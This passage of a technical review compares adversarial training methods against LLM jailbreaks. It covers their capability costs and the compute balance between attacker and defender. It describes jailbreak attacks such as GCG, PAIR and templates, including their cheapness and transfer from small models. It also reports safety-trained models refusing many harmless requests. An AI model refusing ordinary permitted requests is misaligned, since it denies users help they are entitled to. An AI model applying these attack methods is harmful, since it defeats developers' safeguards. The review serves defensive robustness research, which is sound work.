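| MixAT | 80.4 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 85% | 40.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 83.8 | 77.7 | 85.3 | 100% | 99.2% |
| CAT | 84.9 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 92.5% | 52.4% |
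| LAT, prediction penalty | 81.8 | 72.7 | 82.6 | 95% | 78.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 84.8 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 95% | 71.6% |
| MixAT | 86.2 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 90% | 40.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 82.5 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 83.1 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 92.5% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 84.0 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 100% | 92.0% |
| MixAT | 83.9 | 80.7 | 70.3 | 90% | 47.2% |

CAT and MixAT caused almost no capability loss on the two multiple-choice tests. CAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score by only 1.2 points and slightly raised its ARC-Easy score. But it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 13.5 points, and the trained model refused nearly half of the XSTest prompts.

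Dékány and colleagues conclude that MixAT offers the best trade-off between robustness and utility. It is by far the most robust method in their tests and does well on multiple choice, but its MT-Bench scores are lower than CAT's on every model in the table except Zephyr-7B. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT cut the at-least-one ASR to 15%, compared with 92.5% for CAT, but lost 23 points on MT-Bench. That left the model with about the same MT-Bench score as the original Zephyr-7B.

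The released LAT model gives the clearest check on a developer's own figures. Its MMLU score was 2.5 points below the original model's, the same loss that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for Llama 3. The new tests also showed problems that the developers' tests had not. The model's ARC-Easy score fell by 6 points, and it answered only 63.6% of XSTest prompts, although it had answered 99.8% of the developers' harmless requests. Those requests resembled harmful ones in style, while XSTest prompts sound dangerous because of their subject or wording. LAT seems to have made the model more likely to refuse prompts like those in XSTest.

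### Choosing a baseline for R2D2

In Zou and colleagues' tests, the R2D2 model scored 60.0 on MT-Bench, 21% below Mistral-7B-Instruct's 76.0, although their text describes the decline as "over 8%". Neither percentage measures the capability loss caused by adversarial training, because R2D2's developers started from the Mistral 7B base model rather than Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning alongside the attacks.

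The benchmark scores suggest that the starting model matters a lot. R2D2 averaged 61.2 over the six tests other than MT-Bench, compared with 65.4 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. TruthfulQA, on which R2D2 scored 45.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 66.8, accounts for about five-sixths of the gap. On MMLU and Winogrande, R2D2 scored about two points higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Zephyr-7B is a closer match to the R2D2 model because they share a base model, but Zephyr also had preference training, which the R2D2 model lacked. On MT-Bench, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 57.4 for the R2D2 model and 72.8 for Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues measured 50.2 and 61.4, respectively.

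In the fairest comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested the model before and after. MT-Bench fell from 63.3 to 56.9, MMLU from 46.4 to 44.1, and the share of harmless requests answered from 97.6% to 93.8%. The MT-Bench loss is 10%, about half the gap with Mistral-7B-Instruct, but its standard error is 2.9 points, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Refusal training without attacks lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1 points.

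### Refusals that multiple-choice tests miss

The R2D2 model scored within 0.1 points of Zephyr-7B on MMLU but refused 28 of the 40 everyday requests. The MMLU score does not reflect these refusals, which would make the model nearly useless as an assistant.

MMLU and ARC can miss capability loss partly because they usually leave out the chat format, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and where the reply should start. Safety training teaches the model to refuse when these markers are present. Jailbreak tests include them, as do MT-Bench and XSTest. Xhonneux and colleagues object that no real product turns the format on or off depending on whether a request is harmful. Testing robustness with the format and ability without it can therefore suggest a combination of the two that no user will get.

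ARC scoring also misses refusals, because it takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer. A model that would have written "Sorry, I can't do that" is still marked correct if it ranks the right option first.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2's refusals depended on phrasing. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and harmful requests showed the same pattern. Most of the harmful training prompts are commands, so the model seems to have learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content. MT-Bench has more varied wording, which triggers fewer refusals and helps explain why the model's score on it did not collapse.

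Dékány and colleagues ran the multiple-choice tests in both formats to see how the format affects scores. The table gives each model's score minus the original model's score under the same conditions, except that it compares R2D2 with Zephyr-7B.

| | ARC-Easy, no chat format | ARC-Easy, chat format | MMLU, no chat format | MMLU, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B** | | | | |
| R2D2 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −7.8 |
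| CAT | −2.8 | −5.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| MixAT | +0.6 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | |
| CAT | 0.0 | +4.5 | −2.9 | +2.3 |
| LAT, released model | −6.0 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| MixAT | +1.5 | +5.0 | −2.4 | +1.7 |

Using the chat format increased R2D2's accuracy loss on MMLU from almost nothing to nearly 8 points. Refusals probably explain less than half of the increase. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, and R2D2 refused 308 of them. Answering those at its usual accuracy would have added only about 3 points to its score.

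In the same test, the CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 questions, and the original refused none. The CAT and CAPO versions of Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B refused 20 at most.

LAT seems to cause more capability loss when benchmarks leave out the chat format. The released Llama 3 model lost 6 points on ARC-Easy without the format but only about 1 point with it. Dékány and colleagues' LAT-trained Zephyr models may be more extreme cases. The version with a prediction penalty fell from 81.0 to 50.3 on ARC-Easy, but its MT-Bench score was slightly above the original's. The version with sample conversations scored 22.9 on MMLU, no better than guessing, but matched MixAT on MT-Bench. Perhaps LAT preserves a model's abilities only on text that resembles the training conversations. Running ARC-Easy on these two models in chat format would test this.

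CAT and MixAT made Llama 3 better at answering multiple-choice questions in chat format, probably because their training includes many ordinary conversations in that format. This would help any model whose original training left it weak there. A higher benchmark score therefore does not rule out a loss of capability elsewhere, because this kind of gain can mask it.

### Refusals in ordinary conversations after rerouting

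Zou and colleagues included XSTest prompts in the retain set, so a rerouted model's good XSTest score would partly reflect training on the test. They instead measured excessive refusal with 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| | Refused | Number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 3.4% | 17 |
| R2D2 | 10.6% | 53 |
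| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 6.2% | 31 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% | 103 |

Rerouting nearly tripled Llama's refusals but hardly changed its benchmark averages, so someone who looked only at the averages would have missed the increase. Zou and colleagues point out that the refusal rate is still well below that of Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time. The relevant baseline for measuring the loss from rerouting is the original Llama model, though the comparison with Claude may reassure a developer that customers would tolerate the refusals.

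The counting method may explain a little of the increase in refusals. Zou and colleagues searched all the models' answers for typical refusal phrases, but for rerouted models they also counted answers with unusual perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, because these models may produce gibberish instead of refusing. Counting gibberish is reasonable because it doesn't help the user either, but the extra check could also catch some useful answers that look strange.

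### Separating the attack from the rest of the training

A lower score after adversarial training could come from the attacks, from the refusals the model trains on, or from the harmless conversations that are usually included. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the effect of the attacks by training with CAPO's loss, with and without an attack. The table gives the change in score from the original model, in points.

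| | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2B** | | | |
| No attack | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| One-step attack | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Ten-step attack | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| **Phi-3-mini** | | | |
| No attack | −4.1 | −2.1 | −5.9 |
| Ten-step attack | −2.2 | +0.5 | −5.3 |

Training without the attack raised Gemma-2B's scores on the science questions by 9 to 11 points, while training with it lowered them. Phi-3-mini lost slightly more without the attack than with it, so the rest of the training must have caused the loss. The one-step attack uses a tenth of the ten-step attack's compute, but it lowered Gemma-2B's scores by a point or two more on two of the three tests. Xhonneux and colleagues did not tune the other settings for the one-step attack, so better tuning might remove the difference.

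The models trained only on paraphrases allow a similar comparison on MT-Bench and XSTest, since their training used the same harmless conversations as MixAT but no embedding attack.

| | MT-Bench: original, paraphrases only, MixAT | XSTest: original, paraphrases only, MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 61.4, 54.1, 54.3 | 98.8%, 94.0%, 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3, 58.6, 55.6 | 98.0%, 84.4%, 40.0% |
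| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3, 71.8, 62.3 | 99.2%, 71.6%, 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.4, 71.6, 70.3 | 98.8%, 92.0%, 47.2% |

On three of the four models, training without an embedding attack lowered MT-Bench scores by more than four-fifths as much as MixAT did. Adding the embedding attack hurt XSTest results most, raising the refusal rate by 20 to 45 percentage points.

The harmless conversations are a plausible cause of the MT-Bench losses. They make up seven-eighths of the training examples in CAT's setup, which MixAT largely follows, so a strong model spends most of its training imitating answers that may be worse than its own. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' reason for preferring a prediction penalty. LAT models trained with that penalty kept most of their MT-Bench scores, losing 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-14B and 1.1 on the retrained Llama 3. But they were also much less robust than MixAT, so gentler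 training may explain part of the difference.

Sample conversations cannot be the whole explanation, because CAPO uses none and still lowered MT-Bench by 6 points on Phi-3-mini and 12 on Gemma-2B. Training a model on the harmless conversations alone would measure their effect directly. If they cause most of the loss, a developer could recover much of the lost quality by using better conversations, without weakening the attack.

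### Retraining, tuning and chance

LAT's results differ more between teams than those of any other method. Dékány and colleagues ran the public LAT code on Llama 3 but could not reproduce the released model. Their model scored 57.9 on ARC-Easy, compared with 73.1 for the released one, and was less robust, with an at-least-one attack success rate of 67.5% instead of 40%. On Zephyr-7B, which had no released LAT model, they found that any increase in robustness came with a steep loss of capability.

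LAT's developers had warned that its results depend heavily on the settings. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that training is unstable without harmless examples and special handling of numerical errors. Dékány and colleagues did most of their design work on Zephyr-7B, which gave MixAT an advantage over LAT on that model. LAT's poor Zephyr scores are therefore good evidence of what a newcomer might get from the method, but weaker evidence of what experienced users can get from it.

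Chance also has a large effect on refusals. Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT on Zephyr-7B three times with identical settings:

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of MMLU and both ARC sets | 64.4 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| MT-Bench | 54.5 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| XSTest prompts answered | 88.4% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| At-least-one ASR | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The runs are almost indistinguishable except on XSTest, where they span nearly 26 percentage points. All three score well below the original model's 98.8%, so MixAT increases refusals on this model, but a difference of 10 or 20 points between two single runs may only reflect variation between runs. All three models were equally robust in this test, so a developer could reduce refusals by training several and keeping the one that refuses least.

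The set of 40 everyday requests is too small for fine comparisons. A model that answers 12 of the 40 could have a true answer rate from about 18% to 45%. On the same requests, Xhonneux and colleagues recorded 17 answers from the released R2D2 model and Dékány and colleagues recorded 12, perhaps because the two teams ran the model or recognised refusals differently.

Scores are also hard to compare across papers. The unmodified Llama 3 8B scored 65.6, 63.8 and 60.8 on MMLU in three different papers. Dékány and colleagues, who reported the lowest score, normally compress the weights to four bits for testing. Compression alone lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 1.9 points, almost five times as much as MixAT did. A benchmark loss is meaningful only when the same team tested the original model in the same way.

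### Trade-off curves

Comparing one model's scores before and after training measures the capability loss for only one choice of settings. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO, varying the perturbation size limit and *β*. Their proxy for robustness was the loss remaining after a GCG attack, which is high when the attack fails to make the harmful reply likely.

Larger perturbations made the model more robust and less capable. With the largest perturbations, the GCG loss was about 14.9 and the MMLU score was 0. Random guessing would score about 25%, so this model had stopped giving usable answers. With the smallest, the GCG loss was close to 0 and the MMLU score was 39%, the same as the original model's.

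A smaller *β* has a similar effect, because CAPO then requires a larger change in the model. With *β* near 0, the GCG loss was 6.1 and the MMLU score was 25%, no better than guessing. With *β* at 0.5, the loss was 0.8 and the score was 38%.

Drawing such a curve normally requires a new training run for every point. Dékány and colleagues found a way to get one from a single run, by scaling the LoRA adapters after training. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is an original weight matrix and *A* and *B* are the two small matrices that make up its adapter, the scaled model uses

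$$W = W_0 + \lambda A B$$

Setting *λ* to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. Across seven values from 0 to 1.5, attacks on the CAT and MixAT versions of Zephyr-7B succeeded less often as *λ* rose, with a faster drop for MixAT. Above 1, the models quickly lost utility because they refused too much. Between 0.5 and 1, MixAT kept good robustness with little loss of utility. Its utility was similar to or higher than CAT's at every value of *λ*.

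Adapter scaling takes no additional training, but each value of *λ* still requires a full set of attacks, which is 13.3 GPU-hours for 40 GCG searches by the earlier estimate. A developer could use faster attacks to narrow the range and run GCG only on the last few candidates.

Shorter training makes a similar tradeoff between robustness and capability, and it also saves compute. Dékány and colleagues cut CAT from five passes through the data to two on Zephyr-7B. The ARC-Easy score recovered from 78.2 to 81.5, slightly above the original model's, and MT-Bench rose from 53.7 to 57.4. The at-least-one ASR rose from 67.5% to 75%, a difference of three requests out of 40. XSTest scores did not improve, so the shorter run preserved answer quality but did not reduce needless refusals.

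On Llama 3, the static version of MixAT, which prepares its attacks in advance, scored 5.4 points higher on MT-Bench than the normal version and answered 56% of XSTest prompts instead of 40%. But it was also much less robust, so comparing utility alone would have favoured the worse defence.

### Newer tests and reasoning models

Some papers from 2026 measure refusals more thoroughly. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, by Chen and colleagues, compares its method with targeted LAT and three other latent methods on AlpacaEval 2.0 and OR-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and OR-Bench counts refusals of harmless but borderline requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses six tests of reading, common sense and science, along with MT-Bench, 50 XSTest prompts and 1,000 everyday instructions. With 1,000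 prompts, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of less than 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 points with 40 prompts.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could lose ability in ways that short tests miss, because a mistake or refusal at one step can spoil everything after it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests five of them with consistency training, a related defence that does not search for new attacks during training. It uses pairs of prompts, one plain and one altered by an attacker, and teaches the model to treat both in the same way. Both versions of the method roughly preserved ordinary performance, except that one made Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy collapse on tasks without an attack. An average over several models could hide a failure like this.

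SecPO's nearly unchanged scores on general tests are the most encouraging recent result for training that searches for attacks. SecPO trains models against injected instructions rather than dangerous topics, so it should be less likely to cause needless refusals.

There is less evidence on longer tasks. The tool-calling test on which rerouted Llama-3-8B scored 76.0 measures the accuracy of individual calls. If refusals were independent, a 1% chance of a needless refusal at each step would interrupt about 40% of attempts at a 50-step task.

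## How the cost grows with model size and attacker effort

Frontier models, the most capable ones, are much larger than those in most experiments so far. A larger model needs fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example takes so much more compute that total compute still rises. An attacker can also respond to a stronger defence by searching for longer. In the best available experiments, the attacker's compute had to grow by a smaller factor than the developer's.

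### Adversarial training from 8 million to 12 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size.

The models performed six classification tasks: spotting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the less harmful of two, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only the classifiers, which had up to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen2.5.

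Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no difference.

The adversarial training went in rounds:

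1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data, with at most 800 from the pool.
3. Train the model on them, save a copy for testing, and start the next round.

The attack grew from 8 to 64 GCG iterations over the run because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working. The largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60. Even a five-round run includes at least 30,000 GCG iterations, each with 128 tests, but only 5,000 training examples. If every pass processes the whole text, searching for attacks takes more than 99% of the compute.

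After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, though a classifier has fewer abilities to lose than a chat model.

Larger models learned from fewer examples than smaller ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covers adversarial training of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. After five rounds of this training on the spam task, a short GCG attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest.

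This advantage did not offset the extra compute per pass. A pass through the model with 2.6 billion parameters takes about 350 times as many FLOPs as a pass through the smallest, so the larger model would use less compute overall only if it reached the same robustness in less than 1/350 of the passes. A saving of that size was impossible because no run lasted more than 60 rounds.

Howe and colleagues also corrected their compute figures for the largest model, which has 11.6 billion parameters. Their code had sometimes undercounted FLOPs when an evaluation used several GPUs, which affected only this model. A fixed number of attack iterations should take the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, so they scaled the largest model's figures up to match the rest. The error does not affect the comparison of attack and defence below, which stops at 6.7 billion parameters.

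### Compute for defence and compute for attack

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute GCG then needed, per example, to reach a 2% attack success rate. Both axes are logarithmic and show compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute. Each model size has its own curve, which shows how much more compute the attack needs as adversarial training continues.

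If a curve is roughly straight, it follows a power law. With *D* for the defence compute, *A* for the attack compute, *s* for the slope and *c* for a constant,

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double the attack compute. All the slopes in the plot are below 1, but Howe and colleagues do not report their values, so this table uses assumed slopes.

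| Assumed slope | Increase in attack compute when the developer doubles defence compute | Defence compute needed to double attack compute | Defence compute needed to raise attack compute tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 2.2 times | 13 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 100 times |

When the slope is slightly below 1, the developer's disadvantage is small after one doubling but becomes large after several. At a slope of 0.7, a developer must do about 720 times as much adversarial training to make the attacker need 100 times as much compute.

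Defence also takes far more compute than a single attack. On the spam task, the plot covers defences that take roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute, and attacks that take about 0.000001% to 0.0001% per example. In the middle of those ranges, defence takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, that would be about 54 hours for the defence and 19 seconds for the attack on an A100 running at a fifth of its rated peak.

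This gap overstates the attacker's advantage in two ways. At a 2% success rate, each success takes about 50 times the plotted compute on average. The developer also trains the model only once, while each attacker has to search again for each new example. But attackers can share or reuse an attack that works, and for the most dangerous requests a single success may be enough.

### Whether larger models will favour the defender

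Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a model could eventually take more compute than defending it, if the trend in their plot continues as models grow. The curves for larger models tend to lie further up and to the left, meaning that the defender can use a smaller share of pretraining compute and the attacker will still need a larger share.

This effect does not come from measuring both sides as shares of pretraining compute, because dividing both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. But the trend would have to close a gap of about four orders of magnitude. The spam plot covers nine model sizes, the largest about 900 times the size of the smallest, and the film-review plot stops at 2.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues do not estimate how fast the curves move, so their results don't show the model size at which the other side would gain the advantage.

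Other results from the same experiments make the extrapolation look weaker. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. Size made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models than among the Pythia models. Since every slope is below 1, more adversarial training at a fixed model size raises the developer's compute by a larger proportion than the attacker's.

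Howe and colleagues were less hopeful in the earlier version of the paper. They found rough parity on some tasks and an advantage for the attacker on others, and wrote that adversarial training alone would not solve robustness even at larger scales. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) described the balance between attack and defense as "still very offense dominated" and not much affected by size. Gleave added that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The later version of the paper adds larger models, which may justify some of its greater optimism.

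The balance can get worse for the defender when the attack differs from those used in training. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. But the training attacks always put their string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues inserted the string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put it at the start, no model size was reliably protected.

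A more efficient training attack would help the developer, and Howe and colleagues mention latent methods as a candidate. In earlier experiments on chat models, numerical attacks took about 10 to 40 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2. The same saving here, with no loss of robustness, would shrink a 10,000-fold gap to between 250-fold and 1,000-fold.

### The earlier record with images

Research on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied model size, the loss, the amount of data and the number of attack steps, then measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack.

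For the best models at each level of compute, they fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues report that accuracy grows much faster with compute under standard training.

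The formula is too rough for long-range forecasts. With its exponent of 0.01, raising robust accuracy from 71%, the best published result at the time, to 75% would take about 240 times as much compute. But that exponent is rounded. The increase would be about 40 times with an exponent of 0.015, and almost 60,000 times with an exponent of 0.005.

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and compute was not the only reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found that synthetic training images and the choice of loss mattered alongside model size. Their curve measures accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, so it is little help in estimating how much effort an attacker needs against a language model.

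### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

An attack success rate does not measure how much effort an attack takes. If one model gives a harmful answer on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a 100% attack success rate after ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Under Pressure* to measure the FLOPs an attacker needs instead, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it.

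Their method runs an attack for up to ten steps on each harmful request and stops when a judge model classifies the answer as harmful. For each limit on the number of steps, they record the share of requests on which the attack succeeds and the average FLOPs per request. The main measure is this average FLOPs figure at the lowest step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack never reaches half, the measure is infinite.

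The next table gives this measure in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) on HarmBench's requests. The template attack picks from ready-made ways to disguise a request, such as role-play or encoding. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example replies (SFT), then DPO, then RLVR, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

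| | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu 3 8B** | | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| After DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| **Qwen2.5** | | | |
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Original | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
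| With safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3 was most robust after SFT, and the later stages undid part of the gain. Within ten steps, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after SFT, 67% after DPO and 90% after RLVR. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained few attacks and that RLVR's rewards can make the model prioritize careful refusals less. These results cover one model family, so other training pipelines may behave differently. But a developer who runs adversarial training early should test the model again after the last stage, and may have to repeat the adversarial training.

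For Tulu 3, ordinary success rates already give the same ranking as compute. Measuring compute is more useful for comparing different kinds of attack. After RLVR, GCG needed about 20 times as much compute as template attacks to succeed on half the requests, and counting steps would not show this difference.

Safety training on Qwen3-4B slightly raised the compute an attacker needs for PAIR and template attacks, but it made GCG much more effective. The training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings. An average over the three attacks would hide this failure.

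GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. Much of this increase comes from model size rather than better refusals, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and each GCG test takes proportionally more arithmetic. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest.

The template figure probably understates the effect of size. Generating a 250-token answer takes a half-billion-parameter model only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs must come from something else, presumably the judge. The judge's compute does not depend on the target's size, so including it makes the totals for small and large models more similar. The totals also do not quite fit the stated method, since one judge call should take about 32 TFLOPs at the text lengths the paper gives.

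An attacker can also avoid the extra compute a large target requires by searching on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG strings found on Qwen2.5-0.5B broke 15% of requests on Qwen3-8B. (Their description of the set-up names a different source model, Tulu 3 8B.) The success rate soon levelled off, so more searching on the small model would not have helped much. Still, the result weakens the argument that larger models will take too much compute to attack, which depends on the attacker searching on the target itself.

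All these attacks are cheap. The highest finite figure in the table is 521.2 TFLOPs, which takes an A100 about eight seconds at a fifth of its peak speed and costs about a third of a cent at $1.50 an hour. A defence that doubles or triples such a figure will not deter anyone. The attacks were also weak, since they used ten iterations and a full GCG search usually uses 500. "Not reached" means only that ten iterations were not enough.

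Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test models trained with CAT, LAT, MixAT or R2D2. Their measure would suit those methods well, because it puts the attacker's compute in the same unit as the developer's. A developer could run several attacks with much longer searches and report how many extra FLOPs an attacker needs for each FLOP of adversarial training.

### Adversarial training as a share of pretraining

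The published MixAT run on Llama 3 8B took 1 hour and 40 minutes on one H200. According to Meta's 2024 model card, pretraining that model took 1.3 million GPU-hours on H100s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H200s. Pretraining therefore took about 780,000 times as many GPU-hours as MixAT.

The Pythia experiments give much larger shares, partly because Pythia had much less pretraining. The first two rows of this table use FLOPs and show the approximate range of Howe and colleagues' plots for the spam task. The last two rows use GPU-hours.

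| | Pretraining tokens | Adversarial training as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG in rounds | 0.3 trillion | 0.01% to 1% |
| Qwen2.5, GCG in rounds | 10.5 to 18 trillion (estimated) | 0.0001% to 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 15 trillion | 0.00013% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with some GCG | 15 trillion | 0.001% |

The FLOP rules explain the pattern. Suppose the training uses *E* examples of *T* tokens each, and each example takes *a* times *NT* FLOPs, including its attack. Pretraining on *D* tokens takes 6*ND*, so the share is

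$$\frac{a\,E\,T\,N}{6\,N\,D} = \frac{a\,E\,T}{6D}$$

A model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute for both the same adversarial training and the same pretraining, so the ratio of the two doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters *N*. Adversarial training takes a smaller share of pretraining compute if the larger model needs fewer examples for it, or if the developer pretrains the model on more text. Qwen2.5's pretraining used at least 35 times as many tokens as Pythia's, so an identical defence would take a share at least 35 times smaller without using any less compute.

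CAT's average of 9.5*NT* per example can be used to check the measured share. If MixAT uses the same batch size and text length, its 300 updates cover 19,200 examples of up to 256 tokens, and the formula gives a share of about 0.00005%. That is within a factor of three of the measured share, and the MixAT run also spent time on work that FLOPs do not measure.

### Why a frontier model would need a larger share

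The share for Llama 3 8B is tiny because the training covered very little. MixAT trains a model to refuse one broad kind of request in short, single-turn conversations. After the run, 25% of the test requests still succeeded with at least one attack. A frontier developer also has to protect against prompt injection, multi-turn attacks, harmful tool use and attacks in other languages, each of which needs its own training examples.

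Adding a single defense can greatly increase total compute. SecPO covers only prompt injection, but its training run used about 170 times as many GPU-hours as MixAT's.

Compute grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. An agent that browses websites or edits software may read tens of thousands of tokens in one task, and an attack can appear anywhere in them. An automated search for attacks has to run the agent through many steps to find out whether an attack worked. Training then has to process those long records.

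The developer also has to repeat the process. Each round of red-teaming takes more compute as successes become rarer, later training stages can weaken the protection, and every new model needs its own training. The table shows how three such changes would increase the MixAT figure, using assumed multipliers for illustration.

| | GPU-hours | Share of Llama 3 8B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Published MixAT run | 1.7 | 0.00013% |
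| With 100 times as many examples | 167 | 0.013% |
| And texts 100 times as long | 16,700 | 1.3% |
| And five rounds | 83,300 | 6.4% |

This total leaves out the compute for attention, which would add about 50% at 25,000 tokens per text, and for choosing settings and testing the result. A developer could lower the total by reusing attacks across models or by attacking only part of each text. A larger model might also need fewer examples, as in the Pythia experiments.

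With a slope of 0.7, forcing attackers to use ten times as much compute would take 27 times as much adversarial training, which would raise the total in the last row of the table above the compute for pretraining. Howe and colleagues measured their slopes on classifiers trained with GCG, so this calculation is only a reason for caution about extrapolating from a small run.

OpenAI's description of training GPT-Red, the only public account of scale from a frontier developer, also suggests a much larger effort than MixAT's. OpenAI has not said what share of pretraining compute that effort took.
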